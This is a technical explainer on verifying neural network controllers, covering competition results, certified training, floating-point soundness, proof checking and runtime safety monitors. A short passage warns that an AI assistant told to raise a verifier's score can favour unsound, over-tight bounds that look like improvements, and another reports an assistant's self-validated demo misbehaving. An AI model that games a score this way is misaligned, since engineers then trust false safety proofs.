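The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, one has to find values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

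$$\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so two more units for each variable compute $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes all these quantities zero solves the 3-SAT problem. A fast and complete verifier would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

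Unless P equals NP, which most researchers doubt, no complete verifier can be fast on every ReLU network. This result does not show which networks are hard, and engineers only need a proof for the particular network they are using. The limit also doesn't apply to incomplete methods such as CROWN.

The competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four verifiers decided all of them, including the 50 with no solution. Verifying ACAS Xu originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now decide all 186 problems within 116 seconds each.

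### What the competition scores measure

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck decided 3,108.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, decided 1,551 problems. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if the bounds are too loose. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Splitting into cases and the other refinements therefore matter mainly for proofs. The comparison slightly exaggerates their contribution, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU.

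Nearly a third of the problems come from one set on sentence classifiers with only 128 hidden neurons. Without that set, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94 to 91 per cent, and SuperSimple's from 46 to 32 per cent.

These percentages do not estimate how many deployed networks could be verified. A problem set enters the main track only if at least half of the competing teams vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for problems that their tools cannot handle. The people who propose the problems also simplify the networks. The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 in which a much smaller network does most of the image processing. Its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, while a car's camera typically records a million pixels or more. Another proposer replaced a tree of cooperating database networks with one network because verifiers could not easily handle the switch between them.

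Some of the selection instead makes the problems harder. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets, the proposers removed pictures that plain CROWN could verify. The scores are useful for comparing tools on the same problems, which is the competition's purpose.

### Training a network to be verifiable

A developer who can still change the network has more options than one who has to verify it as it is. Certified training adds the verifier's bounds to the training objective. MTL-IBP, one such method, minimises a weighted average of two losses:

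$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

The first loss is the network's error on an altered image found by an attack. The second is the largest error that the interval bounds allow for any permitted change. Training to reduce the second loss tends to produce weights that keep the intervals narrow, which also makes later proofs easier.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used this method to train six image classifiers, which Ladner and colleagues include as a competition problem set. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each classifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per picture. Standard accuracy is the share of pictures classified correctly. Certified accuracy also requires a proof that no change of the stated size alters the answer.

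| Pictures and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

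In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. Those runs alone used more than 830 hours of computing and produced no answer.

The timeouts also make it unclear which network is more robust. In the first pair, the normal network has the higher certified accuracy. But if the property held in every query that timed out, the normal network would reach 72.6 per cent and the wide one 74.6 per cent. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, since a more robust network is of limited use if proving its robustness takes too much computation.

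This training lowers accuracy. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures right, while the networks trained for changes of 2/255 reach about 84 per cent and those trained for changes of 8/255 only about 57 per cent. The 8/255 networks also had fewer timeouts, so a wider input set doesn't always make verification harder if the network was trained for it. The loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a small controller, but it probably isn't for a network that has to find pedestrians.

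### Simplifying or repairing a controller

Abstraction replaces the network with something simpler in the expensive part of the proof. One problem set uses the aircraft taxiing controller joined to its image generator, a network with about 203,000 parameters and four inputs. The researchers approximate it by a set of linear functions, each valid in its own region:

$$A x + b + u_{\min} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; A x + b + u_{\max}.$$

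A network verifier checks this inequality for each region, and the closed-loop analysis can then use the linear functions and the error margin in place of the network. Nine of the competing tools solved all 60 of these problems. A wider margin makes the inequality easier to prove but enlarges the reachable set, so the closed-loop proof may fail.

A developer can instead design the controller so that the verifier has no neurons to analyze. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. They are trained by gradient descent, like neural networks, but the trained result is a circuit of small lookup tables. The verifier finds the action for a cell by evaluating the circuit instead of bounding activations. The division into cells resembles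 the rounding that made the ACAS Xu analysis possible.

Their program, ReachECO, repairs a controller when its safety proof fails. Changing the last action before a crash is often useless. In the braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 25 metres to stop, so a repair that begins 10 metres from the obstacle comes too late. ReachECO therefore works backwards:

1. It runs a reachability analysis until some set of states touches the unsafe region, or touches states from which it has already shown that no safe continuation exists.
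2. It looks for a different action in the affected cells that avoids the failure.
3. If there is none, it goes back one control step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds a repair or reaches the start.
4. It combines the new repair with the earlier ones. Two repairs can conflict if they need different actions in the same cell, and then it has to search further.
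5. It changes the circuit only in the cells concerned and resumes the analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

Kresse and colleagues contrast this with retraining, which changes the controller everywhere and can introduce new failures. They prove that ReachECO always terminates and that any controller it certifies is safe under the assumed model of the plant. With an exhaustive search over actions, ReachECO also finds a repair whenever one exists within the precision of the reachability analysis. They repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car.

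The exhaustive search can become too large. With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, before counting the different cells each step may lead to. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 intervals per variable, four variables give 100 million cells, although the analysis only has to visit those the system can reach. This approach therefore suits controllers with a few measured inputs and would not work directly on camera images.

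### More GPUs

GPUs let a verifier settle more cases per second, but the verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard implementations of bound propagation keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU.

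Those coefficients can take far more space than the network. The first layer of VGG-16 outputs about 3.2 million values. A linear bound on each in terms of all 150,528 inputs would need about $4.8 \times 10^{11}$ coefficients, or 1.9 terabytes at four bytes each. The GPUs at the competition had at most 24 gigabytes. Each value in the first layer depends on only a small patch of the picture, so most of these coefficients are zero, and a verifier can save memory by not storing the zeros. The patches are larger in later layers, so this saves less.

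Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques from the training of large models to α,β-CROWN's bound propagation library, so that several GPUs share the matrices it uses. In tensor parallelism, each GPU stores and multiplies one part of a matrix. In fully sharded data parallelism, the GPUs store the parameters in pieces and gather a layer's pieces when they need them. This raises the limit on network size but requires more hardware and moving data between GPUs. It does not tighten the bounds or reduce the number of cases.

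### Attention and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of similar size because attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then applies the softmax function to the results. Softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1.

The product of two unknowns shows the problem. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, two linear lower bounds on $xy$ are

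$$xy \ge x + y - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad xy \ge -x - y - 1.$$

At $x = y = 0$ the product is 0, but both bounds give −1. Splitting the ranges reduces this error but never removes it, whereas a single split makes a ReLU exact. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, so a verifier can tune the weights just as it tunes the slopes for a ReLU. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable linear bounds for the products in attention.

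The competition's vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads each. They also use an operation that is easier to bound in place of the standard layer normalisation. Each of the 200 properties allows every colour value to change by up to 1/255. With a limit of 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN proved 123, vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70.

The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, most in little more than a second. This result is hard to check because the set's proposers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, leaving almost no properties known to be false that could reveal a mistake. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problem sets.

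For language, the most complete results concern small classifiers that could filter the messages sent to a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and another recognises medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generate variants of the sentence with the same meaning and draw the smallest box that contains all their lists. A verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 such problems, and in 662 of them the classifier gave a wrong answer somewhere in the box. Even a successful proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or new wordings that could fall outside the box.

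Work on generative language models is at an earlier stage. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, which NeuralSAT's developers published in September 2026 as a step towards enclosing the values inside large GPT models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. The property tested is that the model predicts the same next token (a word or part of a word) when the numbers representing the text change slightly. This is a form of local robustness, so it doesn't show that the model would respond the same way to a rephrased sentence.

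With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. These certificates are weaker than the proofs described so far because they depend on a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. With a factor of 1.5 the rate was 54 per cent, but the researchers raised the factor to 2 to eliminate unsound certificates. They then found no unsound certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. This supports the choice of factor but does not prove that it is always large enough.

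## Does a proof hold for the program that actually runs?

The proofs counted in the previous section are about a network as a mathematical function. A car runs the network as a program on a processor, and a proof covers that program only if several further assumptions hold.

| Link | What the proof assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The verifier's code is correct | A bug makes it declare a false property proved |
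| Arithmetic | The network computes with exact numbers | The processor rounds after each operation |
| Network file | The file describes the trained network, and every program reads it the same way | The export leaves out a step, or two programs interpret an operation differently |
| Compiler and hardware | The running program carries out the operations in the file | Software libraries reorder, merge or approximate them |
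| Plant | The equations of motion, and any perception surrogate, cover the real system | A wet road halves the braking force |

A simple mistake in the network file can keep a proof from applying to the car. Suppose the training code divides the distance by 60 before passing it to the braking network, and the exported file leaves out this division. A verifier that feeds distances in metres into the file will then analyse inputs the network never receives.

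### Addition that depends on the order

Most neural networks run in single precision, a number format that keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, but not the number between them. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0, \qquad (16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 = 1.$$

The exact answer is 1 in both cases, but the computed answer depends on the order.

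A neuron that takes a small colour picture as input adds up 3,072 products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of pictures processed together. On a parallel processor, the order can change from one run to the next. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same picture.

The differences are usually tiny. In single precision, rounding changes the result of each operation by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, and the error in a sum of 3,072 products is at most about 0.02 per cent of the products' combined size. Half precision keeps only 11 binary digits, and the same calculation gives a maximum error larger than the sum.

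Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for cases where rounding makes a proof false, using three image classifiers and a program that proves local robustness in exact arithmetic. For each classifier, Murray found pairs of nearly identical images that the running network classified differently, although the program had proved this could not happen. In single precision, the false proofs covered total changes of only 0.00000004 to 0.000002, on a scale where one pixel runs from 0 to 1. For changes of the size people normally certify, between 0.14 and 0.3, Murray found no false proof for any test image. The search could have missed some, but rounding seems unlikely to invalidate a proof that holds with a reasonable margin. The risk is greater when a property only just holds, when the network runs in half precision, or when someone has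 tampered with the weights.

The effect of rounding on a controller also depends on how its output is used. If rounding changes the braking command by 0.0001, the car's deceleration changes by about 0.0005 m/s², which a closed-loop proof could treat as a small disturbance. ACAS Xu instead picks the advisory with the lowest score, so when two scores are nearly tied, rounding can change the advisory from a left turn to a right turn.

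### Two meanings of a sound bound

A verifier also has to round its own calculations. The standard precaution is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which guarantees that the final range contains the exact result. The range still may not contain the result the car's processor computes.

The sum above shows why. If the verifier subtracts first, it doesn't need to round and computes the exact answer, 1. A processor that adds first outputs 0, which is outside the verifier's range. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the exact answer is still 1.

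*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness, which means bounding the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which means bounding the output of the deployed system. It reports that none of the verifiers it tested guarantees practical soundness. Many are not designed to. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations.

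A verifier's bounds can contain the deployed program's output if the processor always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision. In the example, the verifier would add first. The exact sum lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so the range after subtraction is 0 to 2, which contains the computed answer. If the order is unknown or changes between runs, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which the researchers suspect is NP-hard.

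Another solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. The order of addition doesn't affect an integer sum as long as the values stay within range, and engineers can bound the error from converting the weights.

### From the network file to the processor

The standard ONNX file format for networks still leaves some ambiguity, because it has gaps like those that VNN-LIB 2.0 was written to close in specifications. A working group called SONNX, which includes Airbus and Thales, is defining a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes how SONNX members specify each operation both mathematically and at the implementation level, and prove that the implementation-level specification matches the mathematical one. They can then extract C code that follows the specification.

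This gives engineers a trustworthy reference program, but a manufacturer will usually want a faster version. The group proposes testing the faster version against the reference, so the evidence that the two agree would still come from tests rather than proof.

A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) applies general-purpose program verifiers to neural networks written in C. These tools can reason about rounding and other details of the code, but they scale poorly. According to Murray, the largest network in the paper's benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve few of the benchmark's problems.

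Even verified C code passes through a compiler and runs on hardware, so it may not behave exactly as the proof assumes. For example, the machine-learning library TensorFlow replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero, which the standard rounding rules don't allow. Murray therefore ran the networks with a simpler program that follows those rules.

### How often verifiers are wrong

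A verifier is a complicated program, and the annual competition gives some idea of how often such programs fail. A tool that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run this input through the network to check the output. In earlier years, they allowed a small tolerance on the inputs as well as the outputs, so a tool could report an input slightly outside the specified range. Suppose a network returns its input $x$, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1 for $x$ between 0 and 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, $x = 1.00005$ would have counted as a counterexample. A tool that proved the property and a tool that reported a violation could therefore both have been right.

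In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers ran it on a fixed version of a standard program. If the calculated output clearly broke the property, the counterexample counted in full and showed that any tool claiming to have proved the property was wrong. If the output only came within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received its points, but no other tool lost any.

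This rule still allows contradictions. In a set of 50 cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the organisers must have credited both a proof and a counterexample for at least one problem. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too, so the verdict on a borderline case can depend on the software that checks it.

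Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer in the main track marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Place | Number | Where they arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 955 | 17 problem sets, with 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 | networks built from 3-SAT problems |
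| ACT | 10 | 10 | 7 on altered digit images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 6 | 1 | networks built from 3-SAT problems |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs. False proofs are more dangerous, because an engineer can discover an invalid counterexample by running the network but has no such check for a false proof. Agate is an early version of a tool by a single developer, who traces many of its 955 failures to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so that total shouldn't be read as a count of false proofs.

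A low number of wrong answers is not strong evidence of soundness either. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it has found stay within the limit. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and marked only two of its answers wrong. Unless the right answer is already known, the competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and it is possible that none can.

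### Problems with known answers

Some researchers therefore build problems whose answers they know in advance. The 3-SAT networks are one such set. Another is SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. It contains planted counterexamples that the usual search methods are unlikely to find, so it exposes verifiers that treat a failed search as a proof. NeuralSAT got eight of the 60 problems wrong, and α,β-CROWN got one wrong. CORA proved 14 properties, left the other 46 problems unresolved and made no mistakes, as a sound but limited verifier should.

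*Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers on mathematically constructed problems with known answers. It reports several faults in how widely used verifiers handle numerical tolerances, and an implementation bug.

A developer can also test the bounds by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every neuron's value falls inside the range the verifier computed for it. ACT has a check of this kind but still gave ten wrong answers. Such a check can only find errors that the chosen samples trigger.

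### A verifier written by an AI assistant

vibecheck, which came second, had no answers marked wrong. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people develop by telling an AI model in conversation what they want. Its 53 correct answers on SoundnessBench are better evidence than the absence of penalties elsewhere, because many of those problems were designed to expose false proofs.

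The effort of writing a verifier used to limit how many existed. Research groups maintained the same tools for years, which gave users time to find mistakes. If a capable verifier now takes two months to write, an engineer may soon have to judge a proof produced by a verifier that is a few weeks old and that nobody has read closely.

Tuning a verifier to solve more problems can also favour unsound versions of it. A mistake that makes the bounds too tight lets the verifier prove more properties in less time. Unless somebody finds a counterexample, this looks like an improvement, both to a person and to an AI assistant told to raise the score. Comparing several verifiers is less likely to reveal the mistake if the same AI model wrote them all, since they may share it.

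Asking an AI assistant to check its own work isn't enough. In the lecture slides *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) describes asking an assistant to build and validate a program, then finding that its demonstration produced unexpected output. The slides list counterexamples and explanations as the evidence AI agents produce, and machine-checkable proofs as the evidence formal verification produces. A counterexample or a machine-checkable proof can be tested without trusting whoever wrote the program that found it.

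### Proofs that a small program can confirm

Most network verifiers report only that they have found a proof. A proof-producing verifier also outputs the proof, and a second, much simpler program checks it.

The two-neuron network from the section on single networks shows what such a proof could contain. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and the claim is that $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ never exceeds 2.5. Branch and bound split the problem into three cases. For each one, the verifier would record which input limits to combine:

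- If the first neuron is off, $y \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$. Adding half of $x_1 \le 1$ and half of $-x_2 \le 1$ gives $y \le 2$.
- If the first is on and the second is off, $y = x_1 + x_2$. Adding $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$ gives $y \le 2$.
- If both are on, $y = 2x_1$. Doubling $x_1 \le 1$ gives $y \le 2$.

The checker confirms that these cases cover every input, that the straight-line bound in the first case is valid, and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding, and the check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases. If a bug or an AI assistant's mistake produced a wrong number, the check would fail.

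The drawback of these proofs is their size. A proof needs an entry for every case where the search ended, and β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property in the experiment described earlier. The verifier has to store these entries, and the checker has to process them. NeuralSAT's developers and others are working on such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to require them. A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic.

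### Certifiers that allow for rounding

Another option is to prove the verifier itself correct. This is hard for a large program with many search strategies, so researchers have done it for a simpler kind of check. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast a network's output can change. If the score of the chosen class leads another class by a margin $m$, and the input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the lead cannot disappear as long as

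$$m > L\,\varepsilon.$$

The program that checks this inequality for every other class is small enough to verify in a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a formal proof. The certifier in Murray's rounding experiment was verified this way. Its proof covered only exact arithmetic, and the certificates that failed in the experiment were correct under that assumption.

A larger $L$ would not solve the problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's method instead subtracts two error terms:

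$$\hat m - L\,\varepsilon - E_1 - E_2 > 0.$$

Here $\hat m$ is the margin that the running network computes, $E_1$ bounds the rounding error for the original input, and $E_2$ bounds it for every permitted change to that input. With $\hat m = 0.50$, $L = 1.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the margin exceeds $L\varepsilon$ by 0.14. The certificate holds if $E_1$ and $E_2$ are both 0.02, but not if they are both 0.08. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The error bounds apply to any order of addition, although the machine-checked proof covers only one.

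The table gives the share of test images the method could certify for four of Murray's networks. For the last column, the program also runs each image in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, to measure the actual rounding error.

| Images | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | Single precision, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
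| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Allowing for rounding weakens the results only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the input, and those numbers are very large in the CIFAR-10 images compared with the change that Murray certifies. Network size isn't the reason, since the EMNIST network has the same architecture.

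ERAN, an older verifier that can also allow for rounding, has a larger drop in the share of images it verifies when it does so. In exact arithmetic, it verified 41.26 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images as both robust and correctly classified. In single precision this fell to 3 per cent, even though Murray's comparison left out part of the rounding error. ERAN adds an error term for every product it computes, and these terms build up through the layers.

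The new method is also faster. The verified certifier needs tens of hours to compute the constants for the CIFAR-10 network in exact fractions, while Murray's program takes 19.5 seconds, and then a few milliseconds per image. However, nobody has formally verified this program, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray proved the underlying theory in the proof assistant Rocq and checked that the program's exact-arithmetic part reproduces the verified certifier's results.

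Murray used AI assistants for both the proofs and the Python program. A person has to read the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements behind the proofs, and Rocq checks the rest. Murray had to rely on tests and careful reading to check the program.

In double precision, all the certificates still held after allowing for rounding. A braking controller with 700 neurons could probably run in double precision with little extra time or energy, so rounding would be a minor concern. Large perception networks often run on hardware that uses half precision to save time and energy, and Murray's method could not certify any images at that precision.

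## How does a verified monitor keep an unverified controller safe?

A safety monitor avoids most of the difficulties of verifying a network by leaving the network out of the proof. In the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, a monitor checks the system in every control period and switches from the unverified main controller to a verified fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident.

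### The proof covers one period at a time

The proof depends on the recoverable set $R$, which contains states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. Engineers have to establish three things:

1. $R$ contains no unsafe state.
2. If the fallback acts in a state in $R$, the system stays in $R$.
3. The monitor lets the main controller act only if the system is certain to be in $R$ at the next check, and safe until then.

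Suppose the system starts in $R$. If the monitor allows the main controller's action, the third condition guarantees that the system will still be in $R$ at the next check. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback acts, and the second condition guarantees the same result. By induction, the system is in $R$ at every check, however long it runs. The proofs with invariants in an earlier section used the same induction, but there a verifier had to show that the network itself kept the system in the set, whereas here the monitor keeps it there.

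### The braking monitor in numbers

Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with a gap $d$ and a speed $v$. The car can accelerate at no more than $a$, its brakes can slow it by at least $b$, and the monitor checks it every $T$ seconds. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The car then covers $vT + aT^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v + aT$, from which it needs $(v + aT)^2/(2b)$ to stop. The monitor can let the controller act if

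$$d - \left(vT + \tfrac12 aT^2\right) \;\ge\; \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}.$$

With $v = 20$ m/s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b = 6$ m/s² and $T = 0.1$ s, the car could cover 2.01 metres before the next check and then need 34.0 metres to stop. The threshold is therefore about 36.0 metres.

Suppose the gap is 36.2 metres and the controller accelerates fully. At the next check the gap is 34.19 metres and the speed is 20.2 m/s. The monitor now requires a gap of 36.7 metres, so it switches to the fallback, which brakes fully and stops the car about 19 centimetres before the obstacle.

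The threshold depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Smallest gap at which the controller may act |
|---|---|
| As above | 36.0 m |
| The measured gap may be 1 m too large | 37.0 m |
| The monitor checks every 0.2 s | 38.7 m |
| The brakes guarantee only 5 m/s² | 42.8 m |
| The brakes guarantee only 5 m/s² and the gap may be 1 m too large | 43.8 m |

The assumed braking strength matters most. If the monitor assumes 6 m/s² but the road allows only 5 m/s², a car that accelerates from the 36.0-metre threshold hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s, or 30 km/h. The formula must also include any delay before the brakes take effect. At 20 m/s, a 0.3-second delay adds 6 metres to the stopping distance.

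No network weight appears in the condition, so the proof covers any controller that cannot bypass the monitor or exceed the assumed acceleration.

The condition is stricter than necessary because it assumes full acceleration whatever the controller proposes. A monitor can instead predict the effect of the proposed action. If the controller proposes braking at 3 m/s², the threshold falls from 36.0 to 34.3 metres.

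### Where the recoverable set comes from

The car's recoverable set follows from a short formula. For more complicated plants, engineers can compute a set in advance, for example with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, so that the monitor can quickly check whether the next state lies in it. But as Hobbs and colleagues explain, this computation may be infeasible for systems with many state variables, and the sets engineers obtain can be much smaller than the largest possible one. A smaller set is still sound, but it makes the monitor intervene more often.

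The monitor can also test individual states while the system runs. It predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and simulates the fallback from there. It allows the action if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a set of states where engineers have already proved the system can stay safe indefinitely. For example, a car could end at a standstill away from any obstacle, or a spacecraft in an orbit that never comes near another craft.

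This leaves much less to prove in advance, but the simulation has to be accurate. A longer simulation can start further from the final set, but noise has more time to make the prediction less accurate. A simulation also checks only separate moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them. If the plant's behaviour is uncertain, the monitor has to compute a reachable set instead of a single run.

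### Changing the action as little as possible

A monitor that switches between normal driving and full braking can wear out the brakes and alarm the passengers. A barrier-function filter instead looks for the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed. If $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed action, it solves

$$\min_u\; (u - u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot B(x, u) \ge -\alpha B(x),$$

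where $B$ is a control barrier function, as in the section on unlimited time. For the car, $B$ can be the spare distance $d - v^2/(2b)$. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, with negative values for braking, the spare distance changes at a rate of $-v(1 + u/b)$, and the constraint becomes

$$u \;\le\; b\left(\frac{\alpha B}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s with $b = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$, the filter allows an acceleration of up to 2 m/s² when the gap is 60 metres. It requires braking at 1 m/s² at 50 metres, 4 m/s² at 40 metres, and full braking at 33.3 metres. The braking builds up gently, but the filter starts to limit the controller much earlier than the switching monitor, which intervenes only at 36 metres. With $\alpha = 5$, the filter permits full acceleration until about 39 metres, but braking must then build up much faster.

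Hobbs and colleagues give two conditions for the proof. Every action that satisfies the constraint must keep the system in the recoverable set, and every state in that set must have an available action that satisfies the constraint. The second condition is easy to prove for the car because full braking satisfies its constraint whenever $B \ge 0$. It can be hard to prove for other systems, and if it doesn't hold, the filter may reach a state where it has no safe action to output. The formula also assumes continuous time, but a digital filter holds each action until the next check, so it needs an extra margin.

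### Checking a plan instead of proving a fallback

A good fallback can be hard to verify. For example, fifteen aircraft on converging courses can't just stop, and the best available method for separating them may be another neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require the fallback to be verified in advance.

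In this design, the main controller proposes one action and the fallback extends it into a complete plan. A checker simulates the plan and accepts it only if it keeps the system safe indefinitely. For the car, the plan could be to coast for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a standstill. If the checker accepts the plan, the system takes the first action and stores the rest. If the checker rejects the plan or runs out of time, the system continues with the plan it stored earlier.

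Because the checker replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, the system always has a safe plan to follow. It therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, provided that the checker is correct, the model of the plant is accurate and the system starts with a safe plan. A checker that rejected every plan would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller stays in control throughout if the checker accepts every safe plan, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the main controller never makes recovery impossible.

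They tested the design on simulated groups of F-16 fighters, spaced evenly around a circle and flying towards its centre. The main controller sends each aircraft straight across, which would cause a collision in the middle. For the fallback they used the ACAS Xu networks, which Bak and Tran later showed can give advice that leads to near collisions. The networks were designed for two aircraft, so each aircraft ran them once for each of the others and followed the advice for the closest. The first stored plan was for all the aircraft to fly in separate circles forever.

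The checker required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the usual limit for a near collision. It also required each plan to end with the aircraft flying almost level and moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft that fly straight at constant speed and are already moving apart will never come closer, so this condition covers all the time after the plan ends.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with the checker |
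|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the aircraft took much wider detours with the networks alone than with the checker. With 15 aircraft, they circled the centre as if at a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

The half-foot margin is enough only because the simulated aircraft followed the same model as the checker. Wind or a modeling error could use it up. The checker can allow for such errors by computing reachable sets, which Mehmood and colleagues did for seven simulated robots with 28 state variables in about two milliseconds. For the F-16s they used ordinary simulation, which ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the two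 seconds between decisions. If the check finished late, the aircraft would stay safely on their old plans.

### When to give control back

In the original Simplex designs, the main controller stayed off until a person switched it back on. Monitors that return control automatically need a stricter condition for returning it than for taking it away, because otherwise the system could switch back and forth at the boundary.

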